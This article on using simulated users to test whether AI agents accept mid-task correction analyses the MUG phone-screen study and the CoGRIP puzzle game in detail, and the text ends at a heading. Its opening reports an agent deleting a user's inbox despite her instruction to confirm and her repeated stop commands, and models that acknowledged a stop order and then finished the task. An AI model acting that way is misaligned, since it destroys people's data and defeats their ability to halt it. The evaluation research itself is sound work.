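# Simulated users for testing whether AI agents accept correction during a task

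## Simulated users and mid-task correction

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of an interaction with an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete a task, such as clicking through a website, editing files or calling other software. Researchers use simulated users to test how agents behave when a person intervenes partway through a task, especially whether an agent changes course after the person tells it in ordinary language that it has made a mistake.

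People step in for different reasons. Often they could not have written the full request at the start. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own research agent, mentions sources that overturn a task's premise, and users who realise from a half-written report that the agent is pursuing the wrong objective. In other cases the request was clear but the agent did something else. In one of the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file (the text that introduces a software project), saw the agent start running installation commands, interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run for long periods without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during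 complex tasks.

Intervening during a task does not always work. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting on her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, Fortune (2026) reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she sent repeated stop commands, and that the agent had lost her earlier instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input.

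### Four kinds of message

A message that arrives while the agent is still working is an interruption, whatever it contains. Tests often mix four kinds of content, which the table illustrates with an agent booking a restaurant.

| Kind of message | Example | What obeying it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "There will be six of us." | Fill a gap and carry on |
| Changed request | "Make it Friday instead of Thursday." | Replace part of the goal and keep the work that still holds |
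| Correction | "You picked the branch in the wrong town." | Give up a choice the agent made, and perhaps undo it |
| Stop order | "Stop. Don't book anything." | Leave the task unfinished |

An agent can handle one of these well and another badly because they demand different things. Supplying missing information helps the agent reach a goal it already has. To accept a correction, the agent has to treat its earlier work as wrong. A stop order conflicts with the task itself. Munirathinam (2026) found in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that some older models acknowledged such an order and then finished the task, while another usually stopped.

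Stopping an agent also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, so an agent that obeys every correction may still be impossible to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a stop has to take precedence over commands already running, automatic retries, open requests for approval and any helper agents. A late click on "Allow" can still start a step after the user has told the agent to stop. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

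Some direct evidence suggests that agents' performance varies with the kind of message. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on desktop software such as video editors and 3D modelling programs. The two models they compared, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, did best when the user gave concrete feedback on what to revise, worse when the user interrupted the workflow, and worst when the models had to ask for missing information. However, the three kinds of interaction were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

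*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of web agents, uses "revision" for a user who makes a mistaken request and then fixes it. The message may sound like a correction, but the case belongs with changed requests because the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Why a program plays the user

Using real people to test whether an agent accepts correction is slow and expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, on mathematics problems and document writing. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost about $10,000 in all. Simulated users did the same job for less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, add that live trials expose real users to unvalidated systems.

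Human participants are also hard to hold constant. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) used about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or some 180 hours of play, to evaluate each agent. It reports that participants gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes those agents look better than they are and the comparison less reliable. A simulated user can follow the same rules with every agent, and researchers can rerun it later.

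Simulated users are older than language models. By the late 1990s, developers were training spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights, against simulated callers because recorded conversations covered only a small fraction of the possible situations. Some simulators used statistics to choose the caller's next move. Others followed an agenda. In the design that *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes, the program picks a random goal, hides it from the system, and works through a stack of things to say or ask by fixed rules. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning*, reported that strategies learned with a poor simulator scored well against that simulator but failed against better ones. Even the good strategies asked for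 the route, date, time, airline and seat in a single question, exploiting the fact that simulated callers never objected. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) adds that a system tuned too closely to a simulator may also fail with real people.

### The interaction as two distributions

A compact notation comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Mug*, who built a task in which a user guides an agent to the right object on a phone screen. The agent chooses its action from

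$$P_\theta(a_t \mid S,\; c_{[0,t]},\; a_{[0,t-1]})$$

and the user chooses a message from

$$P_\phi(c_t \mid S,\; g,\; c_{[0,t-1]},\; a_{[0,t-1]}).$$

P(x | y) means the probability of x given y. The letter t counts turns, starting at 0. S is the scene, here the screen that both the user and the agent see. The user's message at turn t is c_t, and the agent's action in reply is a_t. c_[0,t] means every message through turn t, and a_[0,t−1] means every action before turn t. The goal is g. The subscripts θ and φ stand for the parameters that determine how the agent and the user behave, respectively. At turn 0 there is no history, so the user's message depends only on S and g. The loop ends when a_t equals g or the turns run out.

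Only the user's formula contains g, because the user and agent would have no need to talk if the agent had it too. In longer tasks, the scene changes after every action, so S needs its own turn number, and a test of the final result usually replaces the simple check that a_t equals g.

The four kinds of message differ in this notation. Missing information is a part of g that earlier messages left out. A changed request changes g itself. A correction responds to a wrong a_(t−1). After a stop order, the right next action is no action, which a loop built to end in g cannot score. Responsiveness is how far, how fast and how lastingly behaviour changes to follow a correction. It is a property of the agent's formula, and it can be examined by changing c_t while holding the scene and the history fixed, then seeing how the probabilities of the possible actions change.

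### What the designer has to decide

The designer of a simulated user has to decide what information to give it. Some simulated users are given the whole goal from the start. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), the simulated user opens with little more than a reason for calling and gives the details only when the agent asks.

A simulated user can give misleading results if the outcome of the conversation is fixed in advance. Many simulators learn from old conversations that someone labelled afterwards, for example with "the customer ended up buying". Tennenholtz and colleagues work through a case in which one product sells 80% of the time, another sells 20% of the time, and the old agent recommended each equally often. A simulator trained with that label learns that half of all conversations end in a sale. If a new agent always recommends the better product, the simulator still produces sales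 half the time, although the true rate is now 80%. In the same way, a simulated user built to "end up frustrated" will complain about flawless work. Tennenholtz and colleagues instead specify traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and let the frustration depend on what the agent does.

When the simulated user should speak is a separate design decision. Wang and colleagues have the user speak when the agent asks a question, when it says it has finished, or after a fixed number of steps. Using a fixed number of steps makes an interruption easy to reproduce, but the timing doesn't depend on whether anything has gone wrong, whereas a person watching the screen would speak on seeing an error.

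A template user fills in fixed sentence patterns by rule, while a neural user's wording comes from a trained model, now usually a prompted language model. Templates are precise but a little unnatural. Language models write more freely, but Dou and colleagues found that theirs were wordier and more polite than real users when not given a detailed profile of the person to imitate. Language models can also make things up, so *ToolTurns* (2026) lets its simulator state its own preferences but doesn't let it attribute a name, number or date to the agent unless that detail appeared in the conversation.

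Finally, the simulated user has to accept the result or give up. The stopping point affects the agent's score, since a more patient user gives the agent more chances. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend products, includes a version that uses a separate prompt before every message to decide whether to continue. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine annotators read recorded conversations while playing the person with the hidden question, to check whether the simulated user had ended them where a person would.

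### Recorded and live tests

Offline evaluation scores an agent on a recorded interaction whose user messages are fixed. It takes few resources and gives every agent the same input, but the recorded messages respond to what an earlier agent did. When Li and colleagues scored their models offline, the wrong selections in the history came from human players, so each model had to correct someone else's mistake. This kind of test does not show whether a model can abandon its own mistakes.

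In online evaluation, the user reacts to what the agent does, so the user's messages refer to the agent's own errors, as a test of correction requires. But two agents no longer face the same conversation, and every result depends on how the user behaves.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, which tests agents on recorded human instructions instead of live ones. The recordings show pairs of people in a simulated 3D house, where one person, the setter, gave instructions and the other carried them out. DeepMind picked 160 scenarios from these recordings. In each, the software replays the recording up to a takeover point, typically just after an instruction, and forces the agent to repeat what the second person did. The agent then acts alone for a fixed time, and other people watch a video of the result and mark success or failure. Ten attempts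 per scenario give 1,600 judgements per agent, in less than a sixth of the human hours that live sessions take.

The suite ranked agents in much the same order as live sessions with people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scripted tasks with automatic scoring reached 0.64, and a measure of how well each agent predicted recorded human actions reached 0.46. Those figures concern the ability to carry out an instruction. The setter does nothing after the takeover point, because the recorded behaviour would no longer fit what the agent is doing, so an agent that picks up the wrong object is never corrected. The team suggested replacing the setter with a trained agent that could respond, which would be a simulated user.

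### What a gain of 25 tasks can mean

The score from a live test is easy to misread, even when the simulator is good. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and gets 40 right at first. A simulated user sends messages about the 60 failures, and the agent ends with 65 right. The gain of 25 may reflect more than how well the agent accepts correction, because the messages also gave it another try, signalled that the last try was wrong, and may have contained details that the opening request left out.

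Three further runs on the same tasks help to separate these effects. In one, the user merely repeats the original instruction after each failure. In another, it sends a message of the usual form with random content. In the third, the agent receives at the start everything that the user would otherwise have told it later. Here are possible results for two agents with the same headline gain:

| Tasks right out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B |
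|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 40 | 40 |
| After the simulated user's messages | 65 | 65 |
| After the original instruction, repeated | 62 | 44 |
| After random messages | 61 | 42 |
| With full information at the start | 66 | 80 |

Agent A got 25 more tasks right, 22 of them because it was asked again and about three because of what the user said. Agent B hardly benefits from repetition or random messages, so it must be using the content of the user's messages. But it would have got 80 tasks right with the same information at the start, so 15 tasks went wrong because the information came after the agent had already committed to a course of action.

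Agent A is plausible. Wang and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6 repeatedly on a set of desktop tasks in which the user says nothing after the first instruction. It solved 28.7% of the tasks in a single attempt and 45.6% when success in any of six attempts counted, a rise of about 17 points without any correction. This is only a rough guide to what repetition can do, because each attempt started fresh, whereas an agent that tries again within a conversation still has its earlier error in context.

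## Template and neural users that correct clicks on a phone screen

The notation in the previous section comes from MUG (Multi-turn UI Grounding), a task and dataset that Li and colleagues at Google Research released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2024. They ran the same five agents with a template user and with a neural user, then had people play the user for two of the agents. Comparing the results helps show how much the choice of simulated user matters.

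Each session takes place on one screenshot from an Android app. One object on the screen, such as a button or an icon, is the target. The user sees which object it is and describes it in words. The agent sees only the screen and the user's words, and highlights its guess. If the guess is right, the user confirms it and the session ends. Otherwise the user writes another command. The agent cannot write back. Nothing on the screen changes between turns, so a wrong choice has no effects to undo.

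### How people corrected each other

Thirty native English speakers created the data in pairs on separate machines, with one playing the user and the other the agent. They completed 77,820 sessions on 31,265 screens from 7,132 apps. The guidelines encouraged users to write the first command casually or to state a goal, and commands averaged about four words. The person playing the agent found the target on the first attempt in 79% of sessions and on the second in 18%. Fewer than 3% took three or more turns. Li and colleagues allowed at most five turns and discarded sessions that were still unfinished. About 20% of the test sessions needed more than one turn. Li and colleagues call these the Challenging subset (the "hard" sessions below).

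A 20% failure rate per screen adds up in longer tasks. If each of five screens carried that risk, the chance of needing at least one follow-up would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

In the recorded sessions, users were not allowed to repeat an earlier command, and the person playing the agent was not allowed to choose the same object twice. A model trained on these sessions therefore gets no examples of an agent sticking to a rejected choice or of a session ending in failure.

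Li and colleagues sorted 200 hard sessions by what the user's second command did. Half of these commands adjusted a relative position, as in "the value before the text". In 31%, the command added information about the target, as when a user who had asked to see the channels then told the agent to click the TV icon. Another 10% gave a direction or a place on the screen, and 3% rephrased the first command.

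Most of these messages both correct the agent and supply missing information. The agent had chosen the wrong object, but the first command was often too vague to identify the right one, and it had misled a human player as well. MUG contains few cases in which the agent made a mistake despite a clear instruction.

### The template user

The template user responds to each wrong choice with a fixed pattern, "Not the X, click the Y to/on the direction", where X is the object the agent chose and Y is the target. The direction describes where the target is, either on the screen or relative to the agent's choice. An example is "Not the icon, click the action notifications on the top right of the screen."

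The program takes the words from the view hierarchy, Android's tree of data about the objects on a screen. For each object, the tree can record a type (such as button or checkbox), any visible text, an identifier the developer chose, and the coordinates of its box. Researchers have written similar templates for feedback on wrong database queries.

A template user is useful for testing because its messages are as accurate as the screen data and always point to the target, and because two agents that make the same mistake get the same reply. However, its messages can include information that a person holding the phone doesn't have. "Action notifications" reads like a developer's label, where a person might say "the bell". The agents receive the same labels as input, so the template can describe the target in the same words the agent was given for it. Human commands match the data much less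 closely. In the validation set, 46% of objects had no text, and a simple program that matched human commands to objects' text scored only 21%.

### The neural user

The neural user is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It first turns each object on the screen into a vector, a list of numbers that combines the object's appearance with its data from the view hierarchy. It then takes as input the target's vector and the session so far, where each command is followed by the vector of the object the agent chose. It generates the next command word by word, always picking the most likely word.

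Li and colleagues trained the neural user to reproduce what the human user wrote next. Only follow-ups are useful for this training, because the first command comes from the human recording for both simulated users. Of the 65,235 training sessions, roughly 13,800 contain a follow-up and only about 1,800 contain a second one, so the network had very few examples of what to say after a correction has failed.

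To measure how human the wording was, Li and colleagues used a score that *CIDEr* (2014) introduced for image captions. For a candidate sentence c and human reference sentences r₁ to r_m, it is

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{u_n(c)\cdot u_n(r_j)}{\lVert u_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert u_n(r_j)\rVert}.$$

Here u_n(c) lists how often each sequence of n words occurs in c, with less weight on sequences that are common across the dataset. The fraction is large when the two sentences use the same distinctive sequences and zero when they share none. The outer average covers sequences of one to four words.

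The neural user scored 70 on its own and 78 when Li and colleagues also gave it the template's sentence as a prompt. They used the prompted version in the tests. This version partly rewrites the template user's messages, so comparing the two users partly means comparing their wording.

A better CIDEr score does not guarantee a more useful correction. "The value before the text" and "the value after the text" share most of their words but refer to different objects. *CIDEr* also found that the score's agreement with human judges kept improving until there were about 50 reference sentences per image, while a turn in MUG supplies one. Similarly, *SimEval-IR* (2026) found that several measures of a simulator's realism were only weakly related to its ability to rank search systems correctly, with absolute correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 when it pooled two datasets.

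### Five agents and two measures

The five agents share one network design and differ in what they read and what they learned from:

- **Single** learned from first commands only. In later turns, it gets all the user's commands joined into one long instruction.
- **Instruction-only** reads every command but not its own earlier choices.
- **Multi** reads the commands and the earlier choices, and learned only to make the final, correct choice.
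- **Imitation** reads the same history as Multi but learned to copy the human player's choice at every turn, including the wrong ones.
- **Offline RL**, which applies reinforcement learning to recordings, also reads a number for how many turns are left. During tests the number is always set to show that this turn is the last, which prompts the agent for a choice that ends the session.

All five learned from the human recordings, and none practised with either simulated user.

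The main measure is success by turn:

$$F1_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} P(\text{the agent first selects } g \text{ at turn } k)$$

F1₀ is the share of sessions the agent solves after the first command, and F1₄ is the share it has solved after the fifth. F1 is a success rate here because there is one target and one choice per turn.

The second measure counts repeated mistakes:

$$\Gamma = P(|\{a_t\}| \neq T)$$

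T is the number of turns, and |{a_t}| is the number of different objects that the agent chose. If the agent picks the same object twice, |{a_t}| is less than T. The neural user sometimes repeated an instruction word for word, so Li and colleagues counted only the turns with a new instruction. This avoids penalizing the agent for ignoring a repeated one.

### What the follow-ups achieved

The table gives success rates in percent. First-command scores come from one training run, and the later scores are averages over five.

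| Agent | First command, all | Template user, all | Neural user, all | First command, hard | Template user, hard | Neural user, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 56.9 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 26.8 | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| Instruction-only | 58.5 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 25.2 | 52.9 | 49.1 |
| Multi | 58.6 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 25.2 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitation | 56.6 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 23.5 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Offline RL | 58.0 | 74.6 | 73.3 | 24.2 | 54.6 | 53.4 |

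Li and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 18 points on all sessions and 31 on the hard ones. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but its tables and abstract support the order given here.) The scores, from a single training run, rise from 56.9 to 75.5 on all sessions and from 26.8 to 57.6 on the hard ones. The starting scores are for Single and the final scores are for Imitation with the neural user, so the gains reflect both the messages and the change of agent.

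In that run, Imitation improved by 18.9 points on all sessions, from 56.6 to 75.5, and by 34.1 on the hard ones, from 23.5 to 57.6. Single also improved when it got the neural user's messages, to 67.4 on all sessions and 45.2 on the hard ones. When both agents got the same kind of help, Imitation finished about 8 points ahead overall and about 12 ahead on the hard sessions.

On the hard sessions, the neural user's first follow-up raised Imitation's score from 23.5 to 44.1, and the next three added about 7, 4 and 2 points. Even after five turns, Imitation had solved only about 80% of the sessions that human players had finished in one turn.

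Unlike Multi, Instruction-only cannot see which object it chose before, but it finished within 1.5 points of Multi with either simulated user. Instruction-only can hardly be reconsidering a choice it cannot see, so for these two agents the follow-ups seem to have worked mainly as extra descriptions of the target.

Results were different with human follow-ups. In the offline test, where the agents read recorded human commands and the human player's wrong choices, Multi scored 59.9 on the hard sessions and Instruction-only scored 53.5. That gap makes sense if half of human follow-ups adjust a position relative to the last choice, because "the one below" means little to an agent that doesn't know where the last click was. The results may differ because simulated messages depend less on the agent's mistake than human ones do, or because Multi learned from human mistakes and had trouble interpreting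 its own.

### Why one agent did better with the neural user

Across all sessions, four of the five agents did better with the template user. Li and colleagues attribute this to the template user's precision, since it names the target and says where to look, while the neural user has learned to be as short and ambiguous as people are. The exception was Imitation, which scored 57.7 with the neural user and 55.2 with the template user on the hard sessions, although the difference across all sessions was under a point.

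Training is a likely explanation, though no experiment in the paper tests it. Imitation learned to respond to each human command as a human player did, one turn at a time, and the neural user learned to write those commands from the same sessions. Imitation also learned to make the players' mistakes, which would account for its low score after the first command. Its errors should therefore resemble those that people corrected in the neural user's training data. Multi and Instruction-only never learned to copy a wrong choice. Offline RL's training did include the wrong choices, but the test setting steers it towards choices that end a session, and it too did better with the template user.

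Older work on dialogue systems shows how strong such a match can be. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task, trained one system with each, and tested every system with every user. Most systems did best, or nearly so, with the user they had trained with. One succeeded in 99% of conversations with its own simulator and in about 31% with another whose sentences also came from templates. The MUG agents never trained with their simulated users, so the effect should be weaker there, but an agent could still do better with a user that learned from the same recordings.

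The choice of user also changes which agent appears best. With the template user, Multi, Imitation and Offline RL score within half a point of each other on all sessions. With the neural user, Imitation leads Offline RL by two points and Multi by four.

### Repeated mistakes and two controls

Imitation repeated its mistakes least often of the five agents. In sessions that it didn't finish in one turn, it still chose the same wrong object again in 40.7% of cases with the template user and 38.9% with the neural user. The other four agents did so in 48% to 62% of cases. The template user's messages begin by explicitly rejecting the last choice, so vague feedback is unlikely to explain these failures.

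However, a low repeat rate would be weak evidence that an agent understands corrections. The interface kept human players from choosing the same object twice, but the models had no such restriction. A developer could add one in a few lines of code, and the repeat rate would fall to zero even if the agent understood none of the corrections.

Li and colleagues ran two controls with Multi on the hard sessions to test whether the content of the messages mattered. In one, the user filled the template with random content, and in the other, it repeated the first command. The paper reports the random control twice with slightly different results, so the table gives both.

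| Follow-up messages | After the first command | After the second | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct template | 25.2 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Random template | 25.2 | 32.7 or 34.0 | 35.1 or 38.6 |
| First command repeated | 25.2 | 29.3 | 32.0 |

The scores after the second command come close to the ideal test of responsiveness described in the previous section, because the screen, the first command and the agent's wrong choice are the same in every condition and only the new message differs. The correct message added 22.6 points, a random one added 7.5 or 8.8, and repetition added 4.1. So about 14 or 15 of the 22.6 points depended on the message's content, and the rest came from getting another try and some sign that the last one had failed.

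Multi therefore resembles the hypothetical Agent B, which used the content of the user's messages. The controls don't include a run in which the agent gets the full information at the start. The first commands were casual by design, and the template then gives the target's name and location. Multi might have done just as well, or better, if it had received the template's description first. Without that run, it is unclear how much of the 22.6 points came from the agent revising its choice and how much came from it receiving a clear instruction.

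There is no equivalent control for the neural user, and the best results in the paper come from it.

### When the simulated user is the problem

Li and colleagues also read 30 development sessions in which Imitation had failed to find the target after five turns with the neural user. The agent had trouble with the screen's layout in nine sessions, with icons in seven, with positions in seven, and with text in six. The neural user's faults were more common. It gave repetitive or uninformative instructions in 27 sessions and wrong ones in 15.

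These problems sometimes began at the third turn, and the paper suggests that a lack of training examples may be the cause. The stale messages then led the agent back to the same wrong object. Such failures lower the agent's success rate even when the user gave it no useful information.

The 30 sessions are all failures, so they make the neural user look worse than it was on average. Even so, a flat score curve by the fourth or fifth turn may mean either that the agent ignores corrections or that it is no longer getting any. The template user avoids this problem because it can work out a new direction from the agent's latest choice.

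### People in the user's place

To compare simulated users with real ones, Li and colleagues had human annotators guide Single and Multi on 500 test sessions. The annotators wrote both the first commands and the follow-ups. The next table compares these results with those of the same trained models with simulated users on the full test set. The last column is the gain divided by the share of sessions that the agent initially got wrong.

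| Agent and user | After the first command | After the fifth | Gain | Share of first failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, people | 50.0 | 59.4 | 9.4 | 19% |
| Single, template user | 56.9 | 68.1 | 11.2 | 26% |
| Single, neural user | 56.9 | 67.4 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Multi, people | 49.6 | 62.6 | 13.0 | 26% |
| Multi, template user | 58.6 | 73.6 | 15.0 | 36% |
| Multi, neural user | 58.6 | 70.8 | 12.2 | 29% |

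Multi scores higher than Single with people and with both simulated users, and Li and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the automatic test is a promising substitute for a human one. The gains are similar, within about two points in every case.

The final success rates, however, were 8 to 11 points lower with people than with the simulated users. Most of that difference was already present after the first command, before either simulated user had given a correction, so the simulated corrections cannot have caused that part of it. The 500 sessions may have been harder than the rest, or the annotators may have written vaguer first commands than those in the recordings.

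The lower starting point also affects the gains, because an agent that fails more often at first has more sessions left to recover. Both simulated users look more helpful than people when the gains are measured as a share of first failures. With Multi, people recovered 26% of these failures, the neural user 29% and the template user 36%. The template user's higher rate is consistent with its access to the screen data, although a harder sample could produce the same pattern.

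The agents also repeated mistakes more often with people than with simulated users. Single chose the same wrong object again in 42.6% of the human sessions and Multi in 39.4%. In the simulated runs on the full test set, the rates were 26% to 27% for Single and 21% to 24% for Multi. Part of the difference must come from the greater number of first failures in the human sessions. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated figures would have expected the agents to accept correction more readily than they did with the annotators.

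Even the agreement on ranking is weak evidence, because a simulator that ranked the two agents at random would agree with people half the time. Li and colleagues chose this pair because the agents had differed consistently on every measure, which makes them an easy pair to rank. Yet with people the gap was only 3.2 points. If the two sets of 500 results are independent, the sampling error on that gap is about six points in either direction. A session-by-session comparison might be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

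Shi and colleagues found that one of their simulated users ranked two systems in the wrong order. With that simulated user, the first system had a success rate of 97.5% and the second 96.5%. With human participants, the second did clearly better, scoring 0.90 for solved problems against 0.78 for the first.

Larger comparisons help less than one might expect. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested a simulated user of conversational search engines on twelve systems whose ranking was known from expert judgements. It compared the simulated user's ranking with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On 2023 data, tau was 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90. Among the six systems closest in quality, it fell to 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. On 2024 data, the same six-system comparison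 reached 0.87.

The human check in MUG also left out Imitation. Imitation's lead over the other agents differs between the two simulated users, and a few hundred human sessions with Imitation and Offline RL would have helped to show which simulated user gives the more accurate result.

### Phone agents since 2022

The MUG agents were small networks trained on a modest dataset, and current models find objects on a screen far more reliably. *GUI-Lens* (2026) reports a method using GPT-5.5 that picks the right spot on phone screens for 98.3% of text targets and 94.8% of icons in the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark. That benchmark uses different commands, so its scores are not comparable with MUG's 57%. Better vision also cannot supply the information missing from a vague command, which was the problem in many of the sessions where human players failed.

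The errors that remain still suit a template of the form "Not the X". The template works only if a wrong click lands on something that has a name. In MUG it always does, because the agent picks from a list of objects, but many newer models output a point on the screen and could hit empty background. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten such models on five datasets and found that, on average, 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another object. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When at least two of them went wrong, two or more chose the same wrong object in 55% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. Corrections written for one agent's mistakes may therefore fit another's fairly often, which would make recorded feedback more reusable than it seems.

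Some newer agents check their own clicks. In *LookAgain* (2026), the model proposes a point, looks at an enlarged image with the point marked on it, and either moves the point or confirms it. A simulated user who spoke only after the confirmation would encounter only the errors that remain after this check, and those may be the ones the agent is least able to notice.

Newer phone benchmarks also use the simulated user to answer the agent's questions. In *MobileWorld* (2025) and *KnowU-Bench* (2026), the agent can ask the user for clarification as well as tap and swipe. This tests whether the agent notices that information is missing, but an agent that is confident about a wrong tap has no reason to ask.

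## Simulated teachers that decide when to speak in games and household tasks

In MUG, the agent waits after every guess, so the simulated users don't have to decide when to speak. A robot crossing a kitchen doesn't pause like that, so anyone watching has to judge whether it is making a mistake or just taking a longer route. In the notation used earlier, the user's message c_t can now be silence, which is usually the right choice.

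When a simulated teacher speaks affects what the test measures. If it speaks at the first wrong turn, it may correct an agent that was about to correct itself, and the agent then gets credit for accepting help it didn't need. The agent may already have done something it can't undo if the teacher waits too long. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried several ways to time the corrections, including distance and time thresholds, a check on which object a robot had touched, and a language model that had the option of saying nothing.

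### A puzzle game with running feedback

Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2023), in *Yes, this Way!*, used a game called CoGRIP. Four or eight puzzle pieces lie on a board of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated teacher knows which piece is the target and describes it. The follower, the agent under test, moves a gripper one square at a time to fetch it. The follower sees only the 11 by 11 squares around the gripper, about 30% of the board, and cannot speak. The episode ends when the follower grips any piece or after 100 steps.

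The teacher's first instruction comes from the Incremental Algorithm, which Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published in 1995 as a way to describe one object among several. The algorithm goes through the target's properties in a fixed order and keeps a property only if it rules out at least one remaining piece.

Suppose the target is a blue T in the top left. The other pieces are a red T, also in the top left, a blue W in the bottom right and a green F in the bottom left. If the teacher considers colour, then shape, then position, "blue" rules out the red T and the green F, and "T" rules out the blue W. The teacher says "Take the blue T". If position comes first, "top left" rules out the W and the F, and "blue" rules out the red T. The teacher then says "Take the blue piece at top left", so the follower also learns where to go.

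The order also affects how natural the result sounds. Van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues (2011) collected descriptions from people for *Generation of Referring Expressions* and found that the order strongly affected how closely the algorithm's descriptions resembled them.

After the first instruction, the teacher watches the gripper and follows three rules:

- When the gripper has moved more than three squares from its position at the last feedback, the teacher says "Yes this way" if it is now closer to the target and "Not this way" otherwise.
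- When the gripper is over a piece, the teacher says "Yes this piece" or "Not this piece".
- If the gripper has not moved far enough after six steps, the teacher repeats the first instruction.

Otherwise it stays silent. Under these rules, the teacher gives confirmations as well as corrections, and it says "Not this piece" while the gripper is still hovering, before the follower grips a piece. The teacher never has to respond to a completed mistake, because gripping the wrong piece ends the episode.

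### How the follower learned, and what feedback added

The follower learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward. The reward came only at the end of an episode:

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{T}{100} + b$$

T is the number of steps taken, and b is +1 for the right piece and −1 for a wrong piece or none. Fetching the target in 15 steps earns about 1.87, while running out of time earns −0.9. The teacher's messages are not part of the formula. The follower started out knowing no English and had to learn that the messages were useful over 10.24 million steps of practice.

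For each order of properties, Sadler and colleagues trained one follower with feedback and one without. They tested every follower on 720 new boards, whose targets were combinations of shape, colour and position not used as targets in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Order of properties | First instruction only | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour, shape | 73.2 | 93.9 | 20.7 |
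| Position, shape, colour | 70.6 | 94.4 | 23.9 |
| Colour, position, shape | 39.4 | 87.6 | 48.2 |
| Shape, position, colour | 25.4 | 78.8 | 53.3 |
| Colour, shape, position | 15.1 | 79.9 | 64.7 |
| Shape, colour, position | 13.3 | 70.7 | 57.4 |

Feedback helped most when the first instruction was least likely to mention a location. When the order was colour, shape, position, the follower averaged 81 steps per episode without feedback and 33 with it. The higher figure suggests that the follower often ran out of time while searching. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the teacher gradually supplying information that the first instruction left out.

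Feedback helped more in harder scenes. Sadler and colleagues tested the followers trained with the position-colour-shape order on boards of 30 by 30 squares with 12 or 18 pieces. Success fell from 73.2% to 39.2% without feedback, but only from 93.9% to 80.6% with it. On combinations of shape and colour that never appeared in training, the followers succeeded 63.3% of the time without feedback and 94.4% with it.

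The follower may have understood the description and used the feedback to recover from errors, or it may have largely ignored the description and played "warmer, colder", which works on a board of any size and with any piece. Sadler and colleagues did not test a follower that got feedback without a description, or one that got random feedback like the control in MUG. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two between the orders mean little.

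### People as followers

The 2023 experiment involved no people, but its teacher's rules came from an earlier study in which people played the follower, *Interactive and Cooperative Delivery of Referring Expressions* (Götze, Friedrichs and Schlangen, 2022). In that study, 90 participants, mostly students, followed instructions from a synthetic voice and used the arrow keys to move a gripper on a larger board with 50 pieces. The voice commented after every three squares of movement and intervened after ten seconds without progress. Participants had three tries per board, and after a wrong grip the voice told them so and repeated the description.

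With the Incremental Algorithm, participants found the target in 94% of episodes and rated the speaker 2.4 on a scale from 1 (machine-like) to 7 (human-like). Every version of the speaker gave feedback, so the study can't show how much the feedback itself helped.

Götze and colleagues also tested a speaker that never described the target. It said things like "Go a bit left", confirmed or rejected each movement, and called "Stop" when the gripper was level with the piece. Participants succeeded in 95% of episodes, so people can play the game without a description of the target, and a trained follower might be able to too. On boards with several identical pieces, participants made 0.24 wrong grips per episode, compared with 0.85 under the Incremental Algorithm. But this speaker gave 5.9 feedback messages per episode instead of 3.5, and participants took 15 seconds instead of 11.6.

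### Putting a price on speech

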